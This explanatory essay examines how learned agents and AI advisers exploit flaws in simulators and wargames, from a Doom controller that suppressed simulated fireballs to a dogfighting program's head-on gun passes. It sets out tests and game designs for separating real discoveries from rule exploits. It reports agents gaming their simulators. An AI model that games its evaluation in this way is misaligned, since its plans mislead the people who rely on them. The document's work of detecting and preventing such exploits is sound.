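Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. From these recordings, one network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks imitated the game. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation and tested it in the actual game.

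In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that in some games stopped the imitation's monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually takes the player into situations unlike those in the recordings, and the network's predictions are wrong in those situations. The controller also received the network's internal state, which a normal player never sees, and this made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

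Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 actual games:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
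| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in simulation did slightly worse in the actual game than a player who moved at random, who survived for 210 steps. With randomness set to 1.15, the simulation was harder than the actual game, and the controller did better in the actual game than in simulation. More randomness than that made the simulation too hard to learn from.

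At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't need to find a trick. This result is an extreme case of ordinary inaccuracy rather than a clean example of exploitation.

Scores in the imitation fell steadily as randomness increased, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the worst setting in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only because they could test in the actual game.

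### How engineers narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which engineers measure the real machine and correct the simulator to match. They might push a robot's leg with a known force, record how it moves, and adjust the simulated weight and friction until the simulated leg moves the same way. This corrects the simulator only for the conditions they measured. The *Doom* imitation was fitted to 10,000 real games of random play and still had exploitable errors, because those games never reached many of the situations that a trained controller could.

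Domain randomisation doesn't require the exact values. Engineers train the robot across many versions of the simulator, with different friction, weights and delays, and look for the policy with the best average:

π* = arg max over π of E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ].

Here ξ is one version of the simulator, p is the distribution from which the engineers draw versions, and J(π, ξ) is the score of policy π in that version. Suppose a fast gait covers 30 metres on a grippy floor and 4 on a slippery one, while a careful gait covers 20 and 18. Training on the grippy floor alone produces the fast gait. Training with half the attempts on each floor produces the careful gait, which averages 19 metres against 17 for the fast one. The result depends on p, since the fast gait has the higher average if more than about 58 per cent of the attempts use the grippy floor.

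Randomisation removes an exploit only if engineers vary the feature it depends on. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, walls and number of boxes from game to game, and fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared when they varied less. But every version let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so box surfing worked in all of them.

Engineers can also build several models and penalise plans on which the models disagree, for example by scoring each plan as

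average score − λ × standard deviation across the models,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If three models give one plan 90, 90 and 30, its average is 70 and its standard deviation about 28. If they give another plan 62, 60 and 58, the figures are 60 and 1.6. With λ at 0.5 the totals are about 56 and 59, so the steadier plan wins. The idea is that models fitted to the same evidence tend to agree where the evidence is plentiful and to diverge where it is thin. Ha and Schmidhuber think estimates of a model's uncertainty help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. If all the models share an error, they will agree on the wrong answer.

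The remaining remedy is to alternate simulation with real trials. Ha and Schmidhuber describe a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the developers use the recordings to improve the model, and the agent trains in the improved model before acting in the real environment again. When the agent exploits an error in the model, the next real trial produces a recording of what actually happens in that situation. They suggest rewarding the agent during real trials for going where the model predicts badly, so that it collects the most useful recordings for correcting the model. Their own tasks were simple enough to need only one round.

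### The dispute over head-on gun attacks

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether programs could learn dogfighting (close-range combat between fighter aircraft). Eight teams produced programs that flew simulated F-16s. In the final, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger five fights to none, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

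DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' own account, that the key to Heron's success was its aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

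The simulator's rules suited this tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, explain that the aircraft fired no simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

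(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

which is 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000. Each program received its opponent's position and speed with no sensor error. An aircraft lost when it had taken enough damage or flew below 1,000 feet, and the rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no damage from flying through an enemy's wreckage.

In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander says the Navy bans head-on gun attacks in training because the two aircraft can easily collide, so pilots don't develop the habit. The commander also thinks a human is unlikely to hit with such a shot, having about three seconds to track the target, aim and fire while avoiding a crash. Heron's program made 15 valid gun attacks in the five fights and Banger made none, but the commander thinks the program's perfect information was an important advantage. The Center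 for Public Integrity adds that keeping 500 feet apart, as pilots do in training, also makes sense in combat, because debris from a destroyed aircraft can wreck the engine of the one behind it.

Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, defended the program in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, arguing that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective. He said the program gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would accept a head-on pass with a 51 per cent chance of a kill.

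Both sides have a point, because the tactic's advantage had several sources. The ban on frontal attacks is a training rule that no enemy has to obey. Banger's habits may have been tuned to such rules, just as Heron's program was tuned to the simulator. Any advantage the program gained from those habits could carry over to a war, but the advantage it gained from perfect information probably wouldn't. Bell said Heron won many fights because its opponent's nose was off by a single degree, so a sensor error of a degree or two could remove much of its lead. Replaying the fights with sensor errors and dangerous debris would show how much of the lead remained. DeMay and colleagues concede that perfect information was unrealistic but report no such replay.

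The 51 per cent threshold makes sense for a program that starts every fight with a new aircraft. An air force that routinely accepted those odds could lose 49 aircraft for every 51 it shot down. Heron's program did far better against other programs, with 213 kills and 16 losses, but it never had to save an aircraft for the next day. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* notes that the trials also left out missiles, radar, wingmen and concerns about fuel. With missiles, one side might win before either came within gun range.

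Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

### What changed before learned agents fought in the air

The next step was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified so software could fly it. In December 2022, programs from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some unspecified differences from the simulator's results.

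Programs first fought a piloted F-16 in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That figure shows how much work it took to move from simulation to flight, but not how much of that work corrected behaviour that exploited the simulator. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose passes. Safety pilots on board could switch the program off at any time but never needed to during the dogfights.

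The engineers moved quickly between simulation and real flights. According to Aerospace America, they often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team can update a program with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

The flights showed that learned programs could control a real aircraft in a dogfight, but they didn't settle the argument about Heron's tactic. The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, so nobody tested a pass at 100 feet, and the Air Force and DARPA haven't disclosed how often the programs won. The flights were also a much weaker test of how the programs would do against an enemy trying to deceive them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A doesn't integrate real-world sensors, contested environments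 or uncooperative adversaries.

### Which remedies would work for strategic advice

Repeatedly testing in reality and correcting the simulation is probably the strongest remedy in robotics. Developers of a strategic adviser can't do this for a whole plan, because they can't run 21 wars in a year and correct the software overnight. The method still works for the physical parts of a plan. For example, a navy can land a battalion's vehicles on a beach, time the unloading and correct the simulation before the next round of training. But no peacetime test can show whether an ally would stay in the war after the port fell.

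Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* argues that physical machines respond far more slowly than computers, which prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour, and that purely digital settings lack this limit. An adviser scored by a simulator trains entirely in a digital setting. Its plan can then stay in a safe for years and influence which ships a navy buys.

An opponent can adapt to a plan, unlike the floor a robot learns to walk on. Red may move its reserves once it learns how Blue plans to land. Measurement therefore works well for fuel consumption and unloading rates, which change slowly, and much less well for an enemy's decisions. A model of Red fitted to ten years of its exercises could be wrong on the first day of a war, because Red can change its doctrine or may have staged some of those exercises to mislead observers.

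Domain randomisation needs no real war, so it carries over more easily, and designers can apply it by varying the rules of an exercise. They would have to do without the check that Ha and Schmidhuber used to choose the amount of randomness. They would also have to reconsider the average in the formula, because an enemy doesn't choose its response at random. Suppose a plan wins 90 games in 100 against four possible responses by Red and 10 against a fifth, while a duller plan wins 60 against all five. The averages are 74 and 60, so ordinary randomisation prefers the first plan. If Red can discover the plan and choose its reply, the first plan is worth 10 and the second 60. Against an adaptive enemy, a better objective is

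max over π of min over ξ of J(π, ξ),

which chooses the plan whose worst result is best. This can be too cautious if Red is unlikely to discover the plan, and it covers only the responses that somebody has put on the list.

Training against opponents that also learn can lengthen the list. DeMay and colleagues trained the most advanced of their programs for the dogfighting trials this way, against saved earlier versions. But such opponents learn in the same simulator, so they might find a good reply to Blue's landing or the strategic equivalent of locking all the boxes.

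Penalising disagreement between models can also be done without a war, but it depends on the models having different errors. Military models often share sources. The Army's rates of advance, for example, passed from one manual to the next. Three models built from the same tables might give similar speeds for Blue's tanks advancing from the port. If those speeds were all wrong, a plan that relied on them would still receive only a small penalty. A model built by another country's analysts from different records would be a better check than two more from the same office.

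## Telling a rule exploit from a real discovery

When a plan wins in a way experts didn't expect, either the game misrepresents war or the experts were mistaken, and the two cases look alike at first. Experienced players jeered at EURISKO's fleets and a Navy commander doubted Heron's head-on gun attacks, but a sound new idea would have provoked the same reactions. Knowing how a program found a plan doesn't help either, because the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

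Real-world testing can sometimes show whether a surprising result is a discovery or a rule exploit. Dharna and colleagues mention quantum optics experiments that an algorithm proposed and researchers dismissed as impossible until later work validated them. Strategic plans can rarely be tried in a laboratory, so analysts have to rely on weaker tests.

### A move that looked like a slip

David Silver of DeepMind credits Move 37 in AlphaGo's Seoul match, which some onlookers took for a mistake, with creating a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. The win alone doesn't prove this, since a strong program can win despite a bad move. Better evidence is that Go players now consider the move reasonable. They have also learned from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that trained for 40 days by playing itself. It rediscovered the standard corner openings, then replaced some with its own,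 which top players now use in competition.

Those Go players are testing the ideas against new opponents, and they can trust the results because the aim was to play Go well. A wargamer who repeats a winning trick in ten more games under the same rules learns only that it works under those rules, not whether it would work in a war.

### Submarine tactics from a marked floor

The Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool in January 1942 to find better ways of protecting Atlantic convoys from German U-boats. Paul Strong describes its games in a paper that Downes-Martin and colleagues included with their report. Each turn represented two minutes. Players commanding the escort ships looked through a canvas screen that hid everything they couldn't have seen at sea. The staff drew the U-boat's track on the floor in brown chalk, which the players couldn't make out.

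According to *The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning* (Sloan, 2019), escort commanders assumed that U-boats fired from outside the ring of escorts, which could be 5,000 yards from the convoy. German torpedoes had a range of 5,400 yards. Captain Gilbert Roberts, who ran the unit, assumed that a U-boat captain who wanted to be sure of a hit would fire from half that range, inside the ring. The games suggested that U-boats slipped in from behind, so the unit designed its best-known tactic, Raspberry, in which most of the escorts dropped back behind the convoy and swept forward with sonar.

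Roberts could check this reasoning outside the game. Strong writes that the admiral in charge of British submarines said he would attack the same way, and that interrogations of captured U-boat crews confirmed many of the unit's assumptions. Escorts also used Raspberry at sea. In October 1942, after U-boats torpedoed six ships of convoy SC104 in one night, HMS *Fame* made a sonar contact four miles behind the convoy during a Raspberry, but the U-boat escaped. Sloan also credits the unit's doctrine for *Fame*'s sinking of a U-boat two days later, but *Fame* was ahead of the convoy then, so the sinking is poor evidence for a sweep from behind.

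Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, disputes much of this story. The story rests on memoirs that Roberts wrote more than 20 years later. Carlson argues that German documents and U-boat captains' biographies contradict the assumptions behind Raspberry, including the one about firing from inside the ring. He also considers Raspberry a modified version of Buttercup, a manoeuvre by the experienced escort commander Frederic Walker. In May 1943 the Navy replaced Raspberry with a version that returned to searching by eye first. Carlson thinks the unit trained escort officers extremely well, but that its staff were experts at the game and not at hunting submarines.

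Results at sea don't settle the dispute. Sloan reports that merchant ship sinkings fell from 120 in October 1942 to 31 a year later. But *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the convoy battles of spring 1943, attributes the victory to a sudden increase in escorts, long-range aircraft and escort carriers. The Navy changed its ships, aircraft and tactics over the same months, so the totals can't show how many ships Raspberry saved. If Carlson is right about the U-boats, Raspberry shows that a game with a false premise can produce a usable tactic.

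### What the umpires reversed before Midway

On 1–4 May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, Japanese officers wargamed their plan aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In the familiar version, told in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled this impossible and restored the ships Japan had lost.

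The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives a different account. The American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and the dice gave nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who ran the game, cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* reappeared in a later game about the next operation.

In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing. High-altitude bombers couldn't hit fast, manoeuvring ships, and dive-bombers sank the carriers. The museum and Rubel both conclude that there were good grounds for overruling the dice. The game had produced a result like the real one through an attack that failed in reality, so anyone judging the game by its outcome alone would mistake a lucky roll for a forecast.

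The serious mistake was to dismiss a possible ambush. In the 2006 article, Rubel recounts that someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on Midway, and that the staff seem to have ignored the question. In *Wargaming for Innovation* (2014), he gives a stronger version, in which a junior officer playing the Americans placed a task force northeast of Midway. American carriers were waiting there in June, and Japan lost four carriers. The ambush required only that the American ships could get there, not a doubtful table or a lucky roll. Rubel thinks the question should at least have led the Japanese to search that sector more thoroughly.

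The evidence for all this is thin. If anyone kept records of the game, they didn't survive the war. The museum traces the story of the reversed hits to one witness, the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo, whose 1951 book contains several known errors. The staff didn't reject all bad news, either. The U.S. Naval Institute's *countdown to midway 27 may 1942* (2009) describes a later round of planning and gaming, which ended on 25 May and exposed a gap in the air searches south of the line from Hawaii to Midway.

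### Rubel on valid knowledge

Rubel calls knowledge from a game valid if it corresponds to reality well enough to help solve a real problem, even if it isn't a forecast. At best, a game can show what could happen and how some causes might lead to some effects. The game aboard *Yamato* would have been useful if it had shown only that the plan included no response to an ambush, whether or not one was likely.

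A game artifact, in Rubel's terms, is a defect in the simulation that corrupts the links between cause and effect, such as an umpire reading a result from the wrong weapons table. The players then respond sensibly to a false result, and their opponents respond to them. An analyst can later find a coherent chain of decisions that started from an error. Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" that is hard to distinguish from insight.

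Formal approval is a weak safeguard. Downes-Martin and colleagues adopted a working definition of validity that requires suitable objectives, play that follows the design, honest reporting and the sponsor's acceptance. They called these conditions necessary but insufficient. For example, a port exercise with an incorrect unloading rate could meet all of them.

For a better method, Rubel turns to the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who studied battles by establishing the facts, tracing effects back to causes and judging the means that commanders used. Clausewitz accepted that some causes of a real victory stay hidden, and he took the outcome as evidence of them. Rubel argues that wargame analysts can't do this, because a roll of the dice doesn't represent the hidden forces of a real battle. When a plan wins a game for no apparent reason, the reason lies in the rules, the data, the dice,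 the umpires' rulings or the players' choices, and a patient analyst has a fair chance of finding it.

### Seven tests on one plan

Suppose an AI adviser tells Blue not to attack the harbour directly. Blue should land at a fishing village 30 km away and reach the port by a track through the hills. The officers think this is absurd, but in 2,000 simulated games it wins 75 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a direct assault. (All the figures for this plan are invented.)

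The analysts first identify why the hill plan wins. Blue wins nearly every game in which two of its battalions get behind the port before Red's reserve arrives. That could be a coincidence, so the analysts hold those battalions back for a day and run the games again. The plan now wins only 41 per cent of games, which confirms that early arrival matters.

Next they look for the rules this depends on and find two. Any number of battalions can use the track in a day, and Red's coastal guns can't fire inland.

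Then they ask whether those rules match reality. A transport officer estimates that the track could carry one battalion a day. Photographs show the guns in concrete emplacements that face the sea. The rule about the guns therefore looks right, and the rule about the track looks wrong.

The fourth test is to change a rule and replay. With the track limited to one battalion a day, the hill plan wins 64 per cent of games and still leads by 9 points. With 2,000 games per plan, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points. With 100 it would be about 7, and luck could easily explain the lead. The analysts also change a rule they believe is accurate, which stops the guns firing inland. When the guns can fire inland, the lead disappears. This doesn't count against the plan, but Blue's intelligence officers need to be sure about the guns.

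| Version of the game | Hill plan wins | Direct assault wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 75% | 55% |
| Track limited | 64% | 55% |
| Track limited, guns able to fire inland | 54% | 55% |
| Track limited, second simulator | 60% | 53% |
| Track limited, Red guards the track | 35% | 63% |

The fifth test is to try another model. A simulator from a different office, which calculates losses differently, gives the hill plan a lead of 7 points.

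The sixth is to let an informed opponent respond. The Western Approaches unit did this with Observant, a search pattern that came from an escort ship, and its U-boat players found a gap that a skilled submariner could use. In the port exercise, Red's players read the hill plan and move a battalion from the harbour to the track. The hill plan then wins only 35 per cent of the time, but the harbour is easier to take, so the direct assault wins 63 per cent of the time.

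If Red knows about both routes but not which one Blue will use, Blue does best to choose at random and take the hills with probability q. Its chance of winning is the same whether or not Red guards the track when

64q + 55(1 − q) = 35q + 63(1 − q),

which gives q = 8/37, or about 22 per cent, and a win rate of about 57 per cent. The hill route is then worth only 2 points more than always attacking the harbour. But if Blue's scouts can see whether Red has guarded the track before Blue commits itself, Blue can take the other route and win at least 63 per cent. The advice worth keeping is to prepare for both routes and scout the track, which is not what the adviser recommended.

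Last, the analysts look for historical or field evidence. In February 1942 Singapore fell to a Japanese army that had come overland through Malaya, so such an approach can work. To estimate how often it works, the analysts would also need to find overland advances that failed. Blue can measure the travel time in a field trial by driving a battalion's vehicles along a similar track at night. If they take two days instead of one, the analysts should put that figure into the simulator and repeat the replay.

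The easier tests come first because they can make the harder ones unnecessary. If the lead had disappeared when the analysts limited the track, nobody would have needed to build a second model or close a road for a night.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 surprising wins are discoveries and 80 are exploits, and that 80 per cent of discoveries and 10 per cent of exploits pass a replay test. Some exploits might pass because the analysts repaired the wrong rule. On average, 16 discoveries and 8 exploits would pass, so a plan that passes would have a 67 per cent chance (16 in 24) of being a discovery.

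If those plans take a second, independent test with the same pass rates, 12.8 discoveries and 0.8 exploits remain, so the chance that a remaining plan is a discovery is 12.8 in 13.6, or 94 per cent. The odds that a plan is a discovery start at 1 to 4, and each pass multiplies them by eight, first to 2 to 1 and then to 16 to 1.

Requiring two passes throws out about 7 of the 20 discoveries. A plan that fails the first test still has about a 5 per cent chance of being a discovery. Whether to pursue it depends on the stakes. A few more search aircraft northeast of Midway would have been a small commitment for Japan compared with the four carriers it lost.

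The starting chance that a surprising win is a real discovery also matters, and nobody has measured it for wargames. A program that compares thousands of plans will tend to rank those that exploit loopholes highest, so discoveries might make up only 2 per cent of its surprising wins. One pass would then raise the chance that a win is a discovery to 14 per cent, and two passes would raise it to 57 per cent.

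The second multiplication by eight is justified only if an exploit that passed the first test still has a one-in-ten chance of passing the next. If both simulators take their road capacities from the same manual, an exploit that relies on a wrong figure in it, and that the analysts missed in the first simulator, will probably survive in the second. If 60 per cent of the exploits that passed the first test also pass the second, two passes raise the chance of a real discovery to only 73 per cent. If the second test repeats the first, the chance stays at 67 per cent.

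Rubel describes a military organisation that made this mistake on a large scale. It combined findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But the findings were mostly comments by senior experts who tended to attend game after game, so one person's opinion could count several times. Rubel also imagines two games in which the enemy sinks several ships of the same new class. One game tests the ship's defences, while in the other the umpires sink ships to see how headquarters will handle the reports. Only the first result is evidence about the ship. Rubel still prefers several games to one, because each may expose a different flaw, but rejects pooling their results as statistics.

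Historical accounts can also share a source. Carlson traces the two books about the Western Approaches unit, and the articles that rely on them, largely to Roberts's memoirs. Ten retellings of Raspberry's success may therefore all come from one witness, and so may ten retellings of the dice at Midway.

### Mixed plans and explanations written after the win

The hill plan was part exploit and part discovery. Eleven points of its original 20-point lead came from the rule about the track, and the other nine came from guns that actually face the sea. That second part was worth keeping, but adopting the whole plan would have sent four battalions up a track that can carry only one a day.

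Correcting one rule at a time can miss an exploit when either of two faulty rules can produce the same win. Suppose the game also let helicopters carry unlimited troops over the hills. Limiting the track might then reduce the lead only from 20 points to 18, because the troops would fly instead, and limiting the helicopters might reduce it only to 17, because they would drive. The plan would look sound after either correction, but making both might cut the lead to 2. Analysts who suspect several rules should therefore change them together as well as separately.

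A persuasive explanation can hide all of this. The official report on the Global War Game of 2000 gave fast, networked command what Rubel, an observer at the game, calls glowing endorsements, even though an unrealistic national leadership had helped Blue win. Downes-Martin and colleagues list three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly. They consider all three clearly present in wargaming. These factors make people less likely to ask hard questions about an explanation they welcome, though they don't prove that anyone is dishonest.

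An explanation can be wrong even when the tactic works. In 1943 German U-boats began using torpedoes that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. In the British countermeasure, Step Aside, an escort turned away from the torpedo's likely path and then slowed to 7 or 8 knots. British intelligence thought the torpedo detected sound in a single forward beam, so the turn seemed to explain the success. Carlson writes that the torpedo actually had two beams, angled to either side, and that the tactic worked mainly because a slow propeller makes much less noise. A captain who credited the turn might have turned without slowing down and lost most of the protection.

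Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any result, so analysts should ask for a prediction before they replay the game. If the adviser attributes the hill plan's success to surprise, it should predict that limiting the track will make little difference and that warning Red will make a large one. The plan loses 11 points from the limit alone, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. The analysts can also tell a fresh copy of the model that the hill plan lost, and ask why. If it explains this invented defeat just as convincingly, they should give the adviser's explanation of the victory little weight.

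## How designers can make exploits unprofitable

Running seven tests on one plan can take analysts weeks, and an adviser can produce another plan in minutes. Designers can avoid much of this work by changing the exercise so that an exploit gains an adviser less than a sound plan. They can make changes before play begins, or change the rules, the umpiring or the scoring. Each change has drawbacks, and most give a determined adviser something new to exploit.

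### Breaking the game before the exercise

Downes-Martin and colleagues advise designers to have playtesters break a game's weak points and then to fix them. They also want analysts to vary questionable assumptions to see how much the results change, and an independent board that can reject assumptions. All this takes time before the game, and the group found that the people whose help designers need often won't give it. Experts who have played many wargames may also overlook a flaw that all those games share.

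Search programs have few preconceptions about how to play, as EURISKO showed. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this makes learning agents useful for finding exploits. But testers still need a way to recognise an exploit. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Wuji, a testing program that found three new bugs in two commercial combat games. It used four automatic checks that its makers derived from 1,349 real bugs. Wargame designers would probably need a person to judge whether each winning plan is an exploit.

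A program that searches only for a high score also tends to keep finding the same exploit. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* when they tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an Electronic Arts ice hockey game. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker in 20 separate runs, and every run ended with one of the same two shots. The developers would have had to fix the goalkeeper's weakness to both shots before the program was likely to find a third.

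The team therefore trained attackers one after another. A new attacker earned no reward for a shot within two metres of an earlier attacker's shot of the same type. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. This shows that the method can rediscover known exploits, but it doesn't show what share of them the method finds.

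In the port exercise, designers could stop rewarding plans that land most of the force on the beach, along with any similar plans, and run the search again. If they judge similarity by location, the next ten plans may land on ten other beaches and exploit the same unloading rule.

The testers should also compare more plans than the advisers will, because a longer search is more likely to find a rare loophole. Anyone who wants to use exploits can learn how from a list of known ones, so Fuchs and colleagues didn't reveal which of their strategies were exploits.

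### A balanced game can still be wrong

Designers can also let a program adjust the rules. *RuleSmith* (2026) does this for a small computer game in which an Empire of farmers and soldiers fights Nomads with fast cavalry. Twelve numbers, such as the damage a soldier does and the cost of a new unit, can vary, which allows about 19 billion rule sets. Two language models read the rules and play each other. If w_E, w_N and w_D are the shares of games that end in an Empire win, a Nomad win and a draw, the program tries to minimise

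|w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 w_D.

A split of 60 to 40 with no draws scores 0.2, and an even split scores 0. After each batch of 16 to 64 games, the program uses the results so far to predict which rule set to try next. A search of 100 rule sets took about 3,500 games.

The Empire won every game under the rules the researchers started with. After tuning, it won 47.6 per cent of 500 new games. Three further searches produced rules under which it won between 49 and 53 per cent.

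This balance holds only for the players who produced it. Under one rule set, the Empire won 48 games in 100 when a small model played both sides. It won 73 when a larger model played the Empire, and 32 when the larger model played the Nomads instead. Three people also played 120 games against the models under tuned rules. The people won most of them, but the Empire still won fairly close to half, with 45 per cent of games against the small model and 43 per cent against the larger one. That is encouraging, but three people are a very small sample.

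Habits that both sides share largely cancel out in the win rate, so if both models neglect supply, the game can look balanced while rewarding that neglect. An even win rate also doesn't mean that the rules are accurate. Suppose the fast beach gives Blue an undeserved advantage, and a program restores the even split by making Red's guns too strong. The exercise now contains two errors, and a beach landing is still Blue's best plan. If Red really is stronger, an accurate exercise shouldn't be even.

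### Rules that change from game to game

Hiding the combat table stops officers from counting factors, but it works less well against a program. Under the invented table, which rounds down, twenty attacks with 29 points and twenty with 30 would often reveal the jump in the chance of winning. Officers in a three-day exercise won't fight that many attacks, but a program can run them in seconds.

Varying the table between games helps more. Suppose software randomly picks the strength needed for the 3-to-1 column before each game, with every whole number from 25 to 34 points equally likely. The thirtieth point then matters in only one game out of ten, so its average value falls from 33 percentage points to 3.3, the same as with interpolation. Designers can vary turn lengths and the final day in the same way. This works only if the adviser doesn't learn the chosen values before it picks a plan.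 The adviser can still exploit anything that stays the same in every version, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they surfed on boxes.

Secrecy can also make a game harder to trust. Downes-Martin and colleagues list "black box" simulations and data that nobody can audit among the marks of a game that deceives its sponsor. A sensible compromise is to hide only what a real commander wouldn't know, let independent reviewers see everything, and publish the rules once nobody will use them again. Blue's players would still be told how fast their own troops unload at a pier, for example, because a real commander would know that.

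Developers can learn a secret rule set from their advisers' scores. For example, they could submit one adviser that lands on the beach and another that seizes the pier, then compare the scores for clues about the unloading rate. Ten hidden on-or-off settings allow 1,024 rule sets, but ten clear yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify the right one.

The secret also wears out when nobody tries to discover it. Suppose every version of an adviser would win 60 per cent of games on average across all reasonable rule sets. Under any single rule set, its win rate differs from that by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developers try several versions on the same secret rules and keep the best:

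| Versions tried | Best version's average score on the secret rules | Its average score on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 60% |
| 20 | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | 73% | 60% |

The apparent improvement comes only from selecting for error, as with the highest-scoring plan in a long search. One *RuleSmith* search, which used a different formula for choosing rule sets, had a similar problem. It reached a perfect balance score during tuning, but the Empire then won 57.7 per cent of 300 new games. The search had chosen its rule set using small batches of games, which can favour a lucky result. This was a single run that tuned rules rather than advisers, but it shows why a final score should come from games that were not used in the selection.

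Organisers can slow the leak of information by limiting submissions and releasing only a ranking, but eventually they have to write new versions. Software can easily draw new numbers, but people have to think of new situations.

### Umpires who can refuse a result

An umpire who can cancel unrealistic simulator results, such as a pistol destroying a tank, prevents players from gaining by plans that depend on them. Yanoschik (2011), in *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication*, describes how the US Army organised this for an experiment with 496 participants and five linked simulations. The organisers decided beforehand which events would justify a correction and how to make it. The umpiring team included representatives of both sides, a technical expert, an analyst and a recorder, under a leader who knew the real equipment.

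Players had to request each correction on a form, and the recorder logged every decision. Without a log, corrections can spoil the data. For example, if umpires restore four of ten destroyed tanks and the enemy destroys them again, the simulator may count 14 kills.

Umpires can also overturn a valid finding. In another experiment at the same laboratory, a Blue player asked for 15 soldiers back because an enemy soldier had appeared "out of nowhere" and started shooting. Red's players explained that the soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position unseen. An umpire who listened only to Blue would have reversed the losses from a successful infiltration.

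AI judges could umpire far more games than people can, but their rulings vary. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this variation on 378 actions from nine scripted games. In these games, a player states an action's chance of success, the umpire turns it into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and had the same AI judges rule on the same actions again. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed between runs.

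| Judge | Adjusting a figure from the rulebook | Setting the figure freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Switching between the two models changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. The amount of freedom the judge had therefore affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

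The total number of successes can stay almost the same even when individual rulings change. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279. The effect on a game's conclusions depends on how many rulings they rest on. One conclusion that rested on 15 rulings changed every time a judge repeated its work. Another, which rested on 190, changed in only one repeat, and only in one of the nine games.

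A right to refuse also helps little if the umpire never uses it. The four judges on Epstein's panel could answer that they weren't sure, but none of them did in 1,511 rulings.

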